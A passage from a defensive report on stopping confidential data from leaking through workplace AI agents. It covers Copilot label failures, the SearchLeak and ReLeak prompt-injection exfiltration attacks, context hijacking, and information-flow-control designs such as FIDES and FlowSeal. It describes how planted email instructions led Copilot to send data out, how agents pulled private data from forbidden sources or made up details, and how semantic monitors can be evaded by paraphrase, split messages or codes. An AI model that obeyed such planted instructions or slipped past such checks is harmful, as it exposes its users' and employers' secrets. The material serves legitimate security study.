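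Microsoft said that the error gave no one access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This fits how Copilot works, since the emails were in the users' own folders. But the label rule is supposed to keep material away from Copilot even when the user is allowed to read it. A director who relied on the rule could have asked for a summary of the week, received one that mentioned the deal, and forwarded it to the sales team.

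In this case the labels and rules were correct, but the software failed to apply them. An administrator checking the settings would have seen nothing wrong. Office365ITPros says that confidential messages routinely end up in Sent Items, so Microsoft could easily have tested that folder. Customers can run a similar test by putting a harmless labelled message in each folder and asking Copilot about it, then repeat it after updates.

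The failure is also a reason to keep an output filter as a backup. If Copilot had copied Norvale's name or the price into a summary, even a simple keyword list could have caught it. The filter would have missed a discreet paraphrase, but while the label rule was failing, no other DLP rule for Copilot checked the answer.

### Outsiders who borrow an employee's access

Prompt injection lets an outsider use Copilot's permissions without having any of their own. Researchers demonstrated this with two attacks, SearchLeak and ReLeak, in or just before the second half of 2026.

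The security company Varonis disclosed the SearchLeak flaw in June. Once an employee clicked a single link to a genuine Microsoft address, Copilot would search that employee's data and send some of it to the attacker, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. The attacker could reach whatever the employee could, including emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no evidence of malicious use.

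One of the three weaknesses SearchLeak depended on is also relevant to output filters. Copilot had a safeguard that made its answers safe to display, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as Copilot wrote it, so data could leave before the safeguard took effect. A DLP filter is a different kind of safeguard, but one that waits for the complete answer would have the same problem unless the software held back the text until the check finished.

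*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December for the security company Cato Networks, describes three such attacks that didn't require even a click. An outsider sent the employee an email, which the employee didn't have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions hidden in it and send confidential data out of the firm. The attacks used different features to get the data out: displaying images, saving files and running code.

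Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026). Microsoft fixed one on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November. Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. As in January, customers were relying on a protection that didn't work as described. One attack got past a documented restriction that should have stopped Copilot's code from contacting outside servers (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026).

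Permissions alone don't stop attacks like these, because the employee is allowed to read the documents that Copilot reads. The label rule should help, as long as Purview keeps the memo out of the model's context whatever instructions the model receives. An outsider who took over a director's Copilot could still steal the director's other emails, but not the contents of the memo. The Next Web similarly recommends giving Copilot less to index, so that a future flaw exposes less.

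Microsoft's rule for external emails stops Copilot from processing messages from outside the firm, which should keep ReLeak's malicious emails out of its context. It wouldn't have stopped SearchLeak, which began with a link. The rule is off by default, and some firms will leave it off because their sales teams need Copilot to read customers' emails.

### Employees who can open too much

Copilot can also reveal a secret without any attack or software error, if the firm has given too many people permission to read it. On 1 December 2026, a comedy sketch on TikTok showed an employee asking Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot found a restructuring plan and told her that her job would end in February. Security researchers already see similar real cases, according to *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026).

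Many employees can open far more files than anyone intended. Firms share whole sites with all their staff, create public links and leave old group permissions in place for years. Microsoft lists this kind of oversharing among the most common risks when a firm introduces Copilot. In a Gartner survey that IDM cites, 40% of organisations had delayed Copilot by three months or more because of oversharing.

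These permissions did less harm when people had to look for files themselves. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that firms had relied on the effort of searching to deter curious employees, whereas "agents don't get frustrated or tired". He said he had seen many cases of agents revealing material to employees who shouldn't have had access to it. He gave no figures, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, so his account doesn't show how common the problem is.

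In the Norvale case, one lawyer could cause this by saving the memo in a folder that the whole firm can open. The sales manager might never have come across the memo, but Copilot could find it while answering the question about the team trip, because the manager would have permission to open it. If the memo had the right label, the label rule would keep its contents out of the answer.

Microsoft also offers Restricted Content Discovery, which hides a whole SharePoint site from Copilot. Office365ITPros recommends using it with the label rule, since it doesn't depend on somebody labelling each file. But neither measure changes who can open the memo. The manager could still find it with some effort, so the firm also has to correct the folder's permissions.

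## AirGapAgent: giving the agent only what the task needs

Copilot's label rule keeps a file away from the assistant regardless of the task. AirGapAgent, a design Google researchers published in 2024, chooses data for each task. An agent booking a restaurant gets a phone number, while an agent preparing a doctor's appointment gets a list of medications. This is data minimisation, the principle of collecting, using or sharing only the personal information a purpose requires. It is also a requirement of EU data protection law.

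### Why an agent can't reveal what it never received

Let S be the secret, X everything the agent receives and O everything it writes. If O depends on S only through X, then

I(S;O) ≤ I(S;X)

The left side is the average number of bits that the agent's output reveals about the secret, and the right side is the number that its input reveals. This relation, called the data processing inequality, means that an agent cannot reveal more about a secret than it was given.

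The proof counts the information that X and O together hold about S in two ways:

I(S;X) + I(S;O|X) = I(S;O) + I(S;X|O)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who already knows X learns nothing more about S from O, so the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(S;O) can't be larger than I(S;X).

The inequality covers paraphrases, encodings and lists of random numbers, because the agent computes all of them from X. It holds even if an attacker controls the agent completely and asks a million questions. If X doesn't depend on the secret, the limit is zero bits, which is noninterference.

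The difficulty is that X includes everything the agent receives, including the user's requests, the results of every tool, saved notes and messages from other agents. Even if the sales manager's assistant never receives the Norvale memo, X still depends on the deal if the assistant can read the directors' calendars.

### A diary with a hospital appointment

Suppose an employee's diary for Tuesday has an oncology appointment from 1 pm to 3 pm, and a supplier wants to arrange a call. An agent that can read the diary may well mention the appointment. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) tested three 2024-generation models on 20 everyday requests containing personal information. Between 81% and 88% of the models' tool calls included sensitive details that the tool didn't need. Privacy instructions reduced this to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model. When asked to add a couples-counselling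 session to a calendar, all three models put the therapist's name in the title, although "Appointment" would have been enough.

Li and Xu also point out that software for detecting personal data misses the name of a well-known cancer hospital. The name has no recognizable format, but it suggests a diagnosis.

Now suppose a small calendar program reads the diary and sends the scheduling agent only "free after 3 pm Tuesday". If the program can report any of 16 starting times, its message carries at most 4 bits. The supplier can't get more than that about the diary from the agent, no matter what the supplier writes. The agent can't mention the oncology appointment because it never receives that diary entry.

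The supplier still learns that the employee is busy until three. Li and Xu count schedules and routines as sensitive data in their own right, and a weekly pattern can suggest, for example, that the employee is having treatment. Suppose a regular contact initially thinks there is a 5% chance of this, and that someone in weekly treatment is busy until three on 90% of Tuesdays, compared with 30% for anyone else. One busy Tuesday raises the contact's estimate to 14%, and four in a row raise it to 81%, if the weeks are otherwise independent.

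The program can prevent this by giving the agent even less. If it offers 4 pm whenever 4 pm is free, and never mentions the rest of the day, its message is the same whether or not the appointment exists. The drawback is that the supplier has only one time to choose from.

### Selecting the data before the outsider speaks

A calendar program works for one narrow task. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) is meant to handle any task a user might describe, so it uses a language model to decide what to share.

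Their standard for that decision is contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, where the norms of the situation determine what is appropriate. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. The same medical history can therefore be appropriate to share with a doctor but not with a restaurant.

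An attacker can exploit this dependence on context by making up a situation, such as an emergency, in which sharing the information would be reasonable. An ordinary agent has both this story and the user's data in its context window, and may treat the story as true. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this attack context hijacking and compare it to phishing, which works on people in much the same way.

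AirGapAgent makes the decision before the outsider can say anything:

1. The user describes the task, such as booking a table at a particular restaurant.
2. A selecting model considers the task and the user's data, and decides field by field what it would be appropriate to reveal. It then copies out the permitted fields.
3. A second model receives only those fields and talks to the outsider.
4. If the outsider asks for anything else, the second model can't supply it. The system can ask the user, who approves or refuses.

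The outsider may convince the second model of any story, but X contains only the selected fields. The name AirGapAgent comes from the air gap in computer security, a physical separation between two networks.

The selecting model has the whole profile in its context when it copies out the permitted fields, so its output could depend on a value it leaves out. This slightly weakens the guarantee. Ordinary software could do the copying instead.

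The design also relies on the user to describe the task honestly, so it protects users from outsiders. On its own, it would not protect the Norvale memo from the sales manager, who could ask the assistant for a briefing on planned acquisitions. The firm would also need permissions that limit the selecting model to documents the manager may read.

### How well it worked

Bagdasarian and colleagues invented 20 user profiles with 26 fields each, and eight tasks ranging from a job interview to a request for film suggestions. In each test, an outsider asked for one field. Usefulness is the share of appropriate questions the agent answered correctly, and privacy is the share of inappropriate questions for which it protected the data. The table gives results for multiple-choice questions on the 20 fields and six tasks where the right decision was clearest.

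| Model | Ordinary agent: privacy without attack | Ordinary agent: privacy under attack | AirGapAgent: privacy under attack | AirGapAgent: usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94% | 45% | 97% | 87% |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 38% | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 31% | 87% | 89% |
| Mistral Large | 89% | 35% | 91% | 90% |

AirGapAgent scored about 90% on both privacy and usefulness, while the attack lowered the ordinary agent's privacy score by at least 49 percentage points. The ordinary agent was more useful because it answered almost anything, including at least 96% of appropriate questions under attack.

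The scores were lower when the agent had to answer in its own words, with Gemini Ultra scoring 84% for privacy under attack and 80% for usefulness on the full set of fields and tasks. Some of the lost privacy came from guessing, since a permitted email address often contains a name, which suggests a gender.

The selecting model also needs a precise task description. When the description gave only a general area, such as "health care" or "recommendations", the model held back 57% of private fields instead of 90%, even without an attack.

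These tests were easy in that the data came in labelled fields and the outsider could ask only one question. Gemini Ultra's high score is not surprising, because it had produced the labels for what was appropriate, though people then checked them.

### Later tests with messier data

Later studies support preventing outsiders from influencing which data the agent receives, but they show that selecting the right data is much harder than AirGapAgent's tidy profiles suggested.

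*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks that involved no attacker. The agent had to post a comment or fill in a form using a chat or email that also contained irrelevant private details. When GPT-4o removed the unnecessary data beforehand, the share of tasks without a leak rose from about 64% to between 84% and 86%, but the share of tasks completed fell by three to five percentage points from a level already below 50%. The researchers considered this unsatisfactory, and got a better privacy score, about 92%, by giving the agent privacy instructions with worked examples.

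*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025), which Bagdasarian also co-authored, reports the hardest test of AirGapAgent's approach. The outsider was an AI agent that could talk to a GPT-5 travel assistant over many turns. The researchers adapted AirGapAgent so that a model decided in advance whether each item of the user's data was relevant to planning the trip, then passed on the relevant items whole and withheld the rest.

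| Information the attacker wanted | Attacks that succeeded: adapted AirGapAgent | Attacks that succeeded: two firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the trip and useful for planning it | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| Related but private | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Unrelated | 64.6% | 0% |
| All | 67.3% | 5.5% |

The figure for unrelated information is the most surprising. An outsider can only guess at data the assistant never received, so the selection must have let a lot of irrelevant data through. The task description was broad, covering activities, restaurants and insurance, and AirGapAgent's tests had shown that vague descriptions make the selection much worse.

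The better-performing system also restricts the agent's input, but it makes data less precise where AirGapAgent would pass it on in full. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", an exact age becomes "adult", and a list of medications becomes a food allergy if the trip requires nothing more. A second firewall turns the outsider's messages into fixed fields such as price and star rating, so the outsider cannot send the agent a persuasive story. In a related test with more users, 88.5% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 29.3% with less precise data alone and 7.8% with both firewalls. The assistant's travel plans were about as good as they were without protection.

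Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that several vague facts can still identify someone when combined, since their firewall treats each field separately. Many of the remaining leaks gave more detail than the task needed, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough.

There is good evidence that agents could manage with far less data than they usually get. In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) started with heavily censored versions of real requests and restored details until the model answered as well as it did with the original request. GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the sensitive details and needed only a vaguer version of another 8.6%, while a very small model could do without just 19.3%. But when asked to predict which details were unnecessary, models often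 kept too much.

A filter built for this purpose may do better. *Minim* (2026) describes one that runs on the user's device and removes parts of a web page before the agent sees it. The filter kept about 12% of the page elements and reduced the study's measure of irrelevant sensitive data by 89.9%.

Newer models also leak when they have access to everything. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), three models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, leaked private information in an average of 51.7% of cases where they engaged with the task. Privacy instructions cut this to between 16% and 19%, and the agents also completed more tasks. Such instructions are well worth adding, but they don't limit what an agent can reveal when it fails to follow them.

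### Keys the agent uses but never sees

Restricting what an agent sees works best for credentials, because the agent needs the access a key provides but doesn't need to see the key. A trusted program outside the agent can hold the key and add it to the agent's requests.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes one such program, a vault made by the researchers' own company, Corvic. The agent names a connection, such as "GitHub", and writes its request without a key. The vault adds the key after the request leaves the agent's environment, and only if the request is going to the address configured for that connection. GitHub's reply then goes back to the agent.

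In this arrangement the agent's context doesn't contain the key, so no prompt injection can make the agent print, paraphrase or encode it. The site's reply must not contain the key either. The vault sends the key only to a fixed address because a site that repeats whatever it receives would return the key to the agent's context.

The researchers ran 16 checks in September 2026, and the vault passed all of them. A request to GitHub succeeded, and the key was absent from the agent's settings and the file locations they searched. Three websites that repeat incoming requests did not receive the key. One other connection failed because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked. This was a small test by the vendor, and it did not cover redirects, where a site forwards a request to another address.

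*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for healthcare, in which a separate program runs beside each agent and holds all the agent's keys. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through that program but can't steal the keys and use them elsewhere. The program also limits how often the agent can send requests, how large they are and where they go.

These limits matter because an agent can misuse a key it has never seen. A hijacked agent can delete files or download customer records if the key permits it. The vault's developers recommend giving keys narrow permissions and requiring human approval for destructive actions.

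### Tasks that need the secret

The most serious objection to restricting input is that some tasks require the secret. A lawyer who wants a summary of the Norvale memo has to let the agent read it. I(S;X) then covers the whole memo, so the inequality no longer protects it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same point about sandboxes, which control whether an agent can reach information but not how the agent uses it afterwards.

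Sometimes a less precise version of the information is enough. An agent booking a meeting room for the closing needs the date and the number of people, but not Norvale's name. The firm can also separate the work, so that one agent reads the memo and can write only to the lawyer, while another deals with outsiders and never sees the memo. When a single agent has to read the secret and write to various people, the firm has to control who receives its output, as FIDES does.

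### Wrong choices and needs that appear later

The selecting model will make mistakes. On the full set of fields, AirGapAgent's selector withheld 90% of the private ones. At that rate, if 20 of a user's 26 fields are private for a task, two would still reach the agent on average. The selector always withheld social security numbers, but it withheld exercise habits only 40% of the time when it should have.

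An attacker can exploit such a mistake but can't cause one, because the selector never reads the attacker's messages. This makes the selector's mistakes easier to find and correct than those of an agent under attack. For routine tasks, a firm can replace the selecting model with a list of permitted fields that a person writes once.

A fixed selection also suits short tasks better than long ones. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists three unsolved problems: working out what data a request in ordinary language requires, keeping the information that flows through the agent's reasoning minimal and appropriate, and limiting an agent's access when nobody knows its exact needs at the start. A phone app's developer can state in advance which permissions it needs because its purpose is fixed, but an agent may discover halfway through a task that it needs another document.

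AirGapAgent handles this by asking the user. For example, a doctor's office might reasonably ask about a patient's lifestyle, even though the patient didn't mention it when describing the task. But each approval adds to X, and asking the user also gives the outsider a chance to deceive the user instead of the agent. Frequent requests would also tempt people to approve without reading.

### The same fact by another route

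Withholding data from the agent achieves little if the agent can fetch it elsewhere. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave web agents a short summary with only the information needed for a task, such as returning a purchase. The website then prompted the agent for a detail missing from the summary and encouraged it to add more in optional fields. Many agents opened the user's account pages and documents, which they could still access.

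Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37% across three agent systems, where 100% means submitting every kind of private detail the test covered. In the job application test, some models instead made up the missing email address. The agents disclosed nothing they shouldn't have when they had a complete summary and an ordinary website.

Telling the agents not to use other sources reduced the leaks in most tests, but cut the share of completed tasks from 53% to 30%. A check just before submission worked better. Another model cleared any optional field in the form that the summary didn't support, which removed more than 96% of the unauthorised disclosure without reducing the number of completed tasks.

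The check looks for permitted information, so unlike a keyword filter, it doesn't need a list of secrets. However, it never emptied required fields, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details in them. Cheong and colleagues say that asking the user to approve the finished form would probably help less, because by then the agent has already read the private sources and the form looks complete.

In *GapLeak*, only the agents' instructions separated permitted sources from forbidden ones. A firm can keep agents from using forbidden sources by having software block them and by starting each task without notes from earlier tasks. Inference from facts such as the directors' calendars and the flight to Denver is harder to prevent, because there would be no obvious reason for the model that selects the data to withhold either from a manager planning a team trip.

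## FIDES: letting the agent read secrets but controlling who receives its output

A lawyer who wants a summary of the Norvale memo has to let the assistant read it, but the firm can still control where the summary goes. It can use information-flow control, which labels every piece of data, tracks the labels as the agent works, and checks them before the agent sends anything. The approach goes back to Dorothy Denning, who in 1976 arranged security labels in a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels combine into exactly one label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) applies the approach to language-model agents in a system called FIDES.

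### How labels combine

A confidentiality label in FIDES can be a list of the people who may read something. When a text draws on two sources, only people on both lists may read it. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

A has to be left out because the combined text might reveal something from the second document, and D because it might reveal something from the first.

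Suppose the board and the lawyers are allowed to read the Norvale memo, and the board and the finance team are allowed to read next year's budget. A report based on both may go only to the board. Combining labels never adds a reader, so the agent can't give a secret more readers by mixing it with public text.

To defend against prompt injection, FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. An email from a stranger is untrusted, and so is anything the agent derives from it.

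### The loop, step by step

The agent still alternates between model outputs and tool calls, but ordinary software outside the model now handles the labels:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions enter the context. The software normally labels them public and trusted.
2. A tool returns some data, and the software labels it. For an email, the permitted readers can be its sender and recipients.
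3. The software combines that label with the label of the context.
4. The model writes its next output, which receives the label of the entire context, because no one can reliably tell which parts influenced the model.
5. If the output is a tool call that would send data to someone, the software compares the label with the recipients. It makes the call only if every recipient is on the list.
6. The tool's result comes back with a label of its own, and the loop continues.

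Under a second rule, the agent may take consequential actions such as bank transfers only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. With the recipient check alone, a planted instruction could still take over the agent, but the hijacked agent could not send the memo to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

### Why rewording the memo makes no difference

Suppose the assistant comes across the memo while looking into the sales manager's question about the team trip. From then on, the labels on its context and on everything it writes list only the board and the lawyers.

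| What the assistant tries to send | Recipient | Keyword filter | Recipient check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deal in the memo's own words | Sales manager | Blocks | Blocks |
| A paraphrase about a takeover in the middle of March | Sales manager | Allows | Blocks |
| "Better not" | Sales manager | Allows | Blocks |
| Five random dates, none of them 14 March | Sales manager | Allows | Blocks |
| A summary with the name, price and date | Lawyer | Blocks | Allows |

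The recipient check doesn't examine the wording, so paraphrasing or encoding the memo doesn't change the result. It even stops the list of random dates. In the last row, the lawyer gets the summary that Copilot's label rule would have prevented.

FIDES was designed for a trusted user, so by default it checks tool calls but not the final reply. That default suits a director using the assistant on the director's own files, but not a sales manager whose assistant can open the board's files. Costa and colleagues note that the software can check every action, including the reply, and the firm would need that setting for the sales manager.

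### One secret restricts everything that follows

After reading the memo, the assistant can't tell the sales manager anything, even that the canteen is closed. The restriction also tightens with each document it reads. If each document is open to a randomly chosen 80% of the staff, after ten documents only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) may read what the assistant writes.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) call this label explosion in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. Software can often trace a value through the variables of an ordinary program and determine that a result doesn't depend on it. With a language model, they write, we can currently only assume that the output carries every label on the input.

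Some researchers are trying to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe earlier work that looks for a smaller part of the context that would produce a similar answer, then has the model rewrite the answer from that part alone, so the new answer needs only that part's labels. *GIF* (2026) instead proposes measuring a passage's influence by slightly altering the model's internal representation of it and seeing how much the output probabilities change. A firm could then ignore very weak influences. I would be cautious about doing this for a short secret, because the experiments with random numbers recovered PINs from influences that were weak in any one reply.

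### Keeping the secret in a variable

FIDES's main remedy is to hide the secret from the model that plans the work. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context's, the software stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.

Suppose a director asks the assistant to send the memo to the lawyers and then remind the sales team about their expenses. The planning model tells the email tool to send the lawyers the variable holding the memo. The software replaces the variable's name with the memo, checks the memo's label against the recipients and sends it. The planning model hasn't read the memo, so its context is still public and the model can write to the sales team.

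If the lawyers want a summary, the planning model calls a second language model to write one. This quarantined model can read the variable but can't call any tools. Its summary goes into another variable with the same label as the memo. The developer Simon Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual-model pattern.

CaMeL, also from 2025, applies the same pattern more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a program before seeing any tool results. Special software then runs the program, tracking where each value came from and who may receive it. The planning model can't revise the program in response to tool results. In FIDES, the planning model can open a variable and read the contents, but its context then takes on the variable's label.

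### Yes-or-no answers

Some plans depend on what a document contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that should create a calendar event if one of three emails contains a meeting request. The planning model doesn't need to read the emails to choose the next step. It asks the quarantined model whether there is a request, and the software restricts the answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

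FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, because a narrow type limits how much information the answer can carry. A firm can then allow the agent to act on a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email while forbidding it to act on the email's text.

This protects better against prompt injection than against leaks. An outsider can hardly fit an instruction into the word "yes", but that word can still tell the sales manager that there is a deal. A series of answers can also reveal a longer secret, like the PIN that 14 yes-or-no questions could reveal, so a firm that lets such answers leave the permitted group has to limit their number.

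### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, and prompt-injection attacks on those tasks. The ordinary planner in the table has no variables, so all tool results go directly into its context. The last column is the average over the four settings, without attacks.

| Planner, using GPT-4o | Successful attacks without checks | Successful attacks with checks | Tasks completed with checks |
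|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 152 | 0 | 42% |
| Variables that the model can't open | 0 | 0 | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 50% |

With suitable policies, the checks stopped every attack, whichever planner the agent used. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and found that none were real. But FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary planner under the same checks, and 16 points more with o1, a better reasoning model.

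FIDES still completed considerably fewer tasks than the ordinary planner, which completed about 84% with GPT-4o and no checks. Some of the loss was intended, since many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. In other cases, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or opened a variable unnecessarily. Better models should make fewer of these mistakes, and o1 already did.

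These results are stronger evidence about prompt injection than about secrecy. In the tests, FIDES put data into variables only if it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential. The researchers also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers, because few of the tasks needed it. None of the tests included a curious employee trying to learn confidential information from an agent that was working normally.

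### What FIDES guarantees

The guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Let g be the combined effect of any particular sequence of the agent's actions on the firm's data. If two versions of that data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in their secret parts, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) also differ only in their secret parts. A given sequence of actions therefore never copies secret data, or anything computed from it, to a public place.

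Noninterference would also require that the secret not visibly affect which actions the agent takes, and FIDES doesn't ensure this. Suppose the assistant has two public web pages in variables, one about hiking trails and one about museums. It reads the memo, then sends the manager the page about trails if there is a deal and the page about museums if there isn't. The recipient check allows both pages because anyone may read them, but the choice between them reveals one bit about the memo. If the assistant sent five public pages in an order that depended on the memo, the 120 possible orders could reveal up to 6.9 bits, more than enough to pick out Norvale from ten competitors.

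An assistant is unlikely to do the second of these by accident, but whether it sends anything at all can easily depend on a secret. Costa and colleagues say that preventing such leaks would essentially mean banning all public actions once the agent has read anything secret, which they consider too restrictive. Their guarantee also does not cover clues such as how long the agent takes.

A refusal is another visible effect, unless the assistant searches with the manager's own permissions, as Copilot does, and so never finds the memo.

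The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the software takes labels from file permissions, a confidential memo in a folder that the whole firm can open will be labeled as readable by the whole firm. A less obvious problem is that FIDES labels what the user types as public unless the firm chooses otherwise. If a director writes "We close the Norvale deal in Denver on 14 March, find me a hotel", the secret enters the context with a public label, and the agent may repeat it to anyone.

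Correct labels don't prevent inference either. FIDES would let the assistant tell the sales manager about the directors' cleared calendars and the lawyers' flight to Denver, because all staff may see both.

### What newer systems have improved

Several systems from 2026 reduce the cost of the checks or close some of these gaps.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) observe in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that FIDES's planning model isn't given the policies, so it triggers refusals it could have avoided. Their system, Prudentia, gives the model the labels and policies and has it justify opening a variable before it does so. Prudentia can also prompt the user to vouch for an untrusted document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each job.

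On AgentDojo with the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals in total, compared with about 37 for a version of FIDES that asked a person to approve any action that failed a check. Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks, however (73.2% against 75.7%). With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

*FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) extends labels to the command line. FIDES can check an email before sending it because the email tool always performs the same kind of action, but a typed command may run a script that opens files the command doesn't name. Flowsh therefore tracks which files and websites each command uses and combines their labels as the command runs. It holds back changes to files until they pass its checks, and blocks forbidden network requests before they are sent. It also stores labels with the files, so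 if the agent saves a summary of the memo, the summary will still be restricted when a later session opens it.

Compared with a lax sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee an action was safe, Flowsh cut approvals per completed task from 6.7 to 1.2 on 17 office-type tasks, and from 9.7 to 0.4 on a set of programming and system tasks. Completion rates fell by 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points, respectively. In tests where the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading a planted instruction, none of 40 attacks succeeded, even with nobody available to approve or refuse actions.

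Without an approver, though, Flowsh completed only 59% of the office-type tasks, down from 88%. All the failures were in tasks that involved both confidential and untrusted data, where it succeeded in 6 of 27 runs. An assistant that answers outside email using internal files routinely combines the two.

SPA (Girrens and Wang, 2026) deals with the leak through the agent's choices. Its planning model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and software then checks every branch. If a step happens only when the memo mentions March, that step gets the memo's label, even if it only sends a public web page. The web pages about trails and museums would therefore fail the check. SPA also checks what the user will see and keeps labels on results it saves for later requests.

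SPA approves or rejects a plan using labels alone, before it reads the data, so the decision can't depend on what the memo contains. This removes one way a refusal could reveal the memo's contents. However, the checks reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because they rejected plans that used untrusted data in important actions. Those figures come from GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. A stronger model might complete more tasks, but it still couldn't complete those that the policy forbids.

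### When a model decides what to release

Somebody will eventually want to send information to people who are not on its label. A director may want the assistant to advise the sales team to avoid mid-March, knowing that the advice depends on the deal. The information must then be declassified, and its protection depends on whether the decision to release it is sound.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a design that gives that decision to a language model. Software outside the agent intercepts everything the agent tries to send. It lets messages to trusted recipients through and blocks those to recipients on a blacklist. For all other recipients, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and labels it "safe" or "blocked". This model isn't given the conversation, so an outsider can't manipulate it directly.

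Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model wrongly answers "safe". The software always runs the check, but the theorem does not show that the model will answer correctly. Their tests show how much confidentiality depends on that answer. In the attack below, the outsider presented the request for private data as ordinary teamwork.

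| Checking model | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Replaced by "always safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Replaced by "always blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |

Across all the attacks, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items, while a defence that relied on instructions to the agent leaked up to 75.6%. FlowSeal's results are good for a semantic filter. Its checking model has an advantage over most semantic filters because it can compare the message with the actual secrets.

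But it also has the weaknesses of a semantic filter. Shim and colleagues name paraphrase as its main failure, and suggest that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless. It can't recognise a code that the agent and the recipient have agreed on, and because it is kept away from the conversation, it can't detect them agreeing on one. In a test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leaks from 34.7% to zero, but the test counted a leak only if the private fact appeared word for word.

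The checking model can also be too restrictive. When the data's owner was willing to agree to its release, the agent disclosed only 33% of the authorised items, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences tested, partly because it asked for consent less often.

FIDES checks recipients with ordinary software, so Shim and colleagues are mistaken when they write that it leaves policy enforcement to the language model. The difference matters because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases that a 99% reliable monitor gets wrong. If the attempts are independent, 69 tries would give the attacker an even chance of getting past the monitor at least once, whereas a recipient check with correct labels gives the same answer every time.

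### Approval by a person or by a fixed rule

Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting Prudentia's users declassify whole documents, because whether a release is appropriate usually depends on the situation. Instead, they have a person approve each tool call. A director can see the exact advice to the sales team and who will receive it, and may approve "Better not" but reject the paraphrase about a takeover.

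The approver must already be allowed to know the secret. In most of these systems the user is the approver, which makes sense when the threat comes from an outsider. When the sales manager is the user, the approval request has to go to a director, and the manager shouldn't be able to tell that it was sent there.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users accept about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests pile up. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often people make mistakes. Fewer requests should still help. In 39 of 45 attacks on Flowsh, the first approval request was about the attack itself. But those tests used a simulated approver that never made a mistake, and the researchers say it is still unverified whether Flowsh's extra information helps real people decide.

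A fixed rule can be wrong for a whole class of messages. In their tests, Flowsh and Prudentia both use a rule called robust declassification, which lets the agent send confidential data to people who aren't on its label if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, because the user then probably wanted the release. This stops an outsider from stealing the Norvale memo by prompt injection. It doesn't prevent an accidental leak, because the memo is a trusted document and the sales manager is a trusted user. An assistant that had read only the memo and the manager's messages could email the manager the entire memo without breaking the rule. Kim, Trampert and colleagues say that a firm can switch this exception off in Flowsh, but the agent then needs more approvals and completes fewer tasks. A firm that wants to keep a secret from its own staff would have to switch it off.

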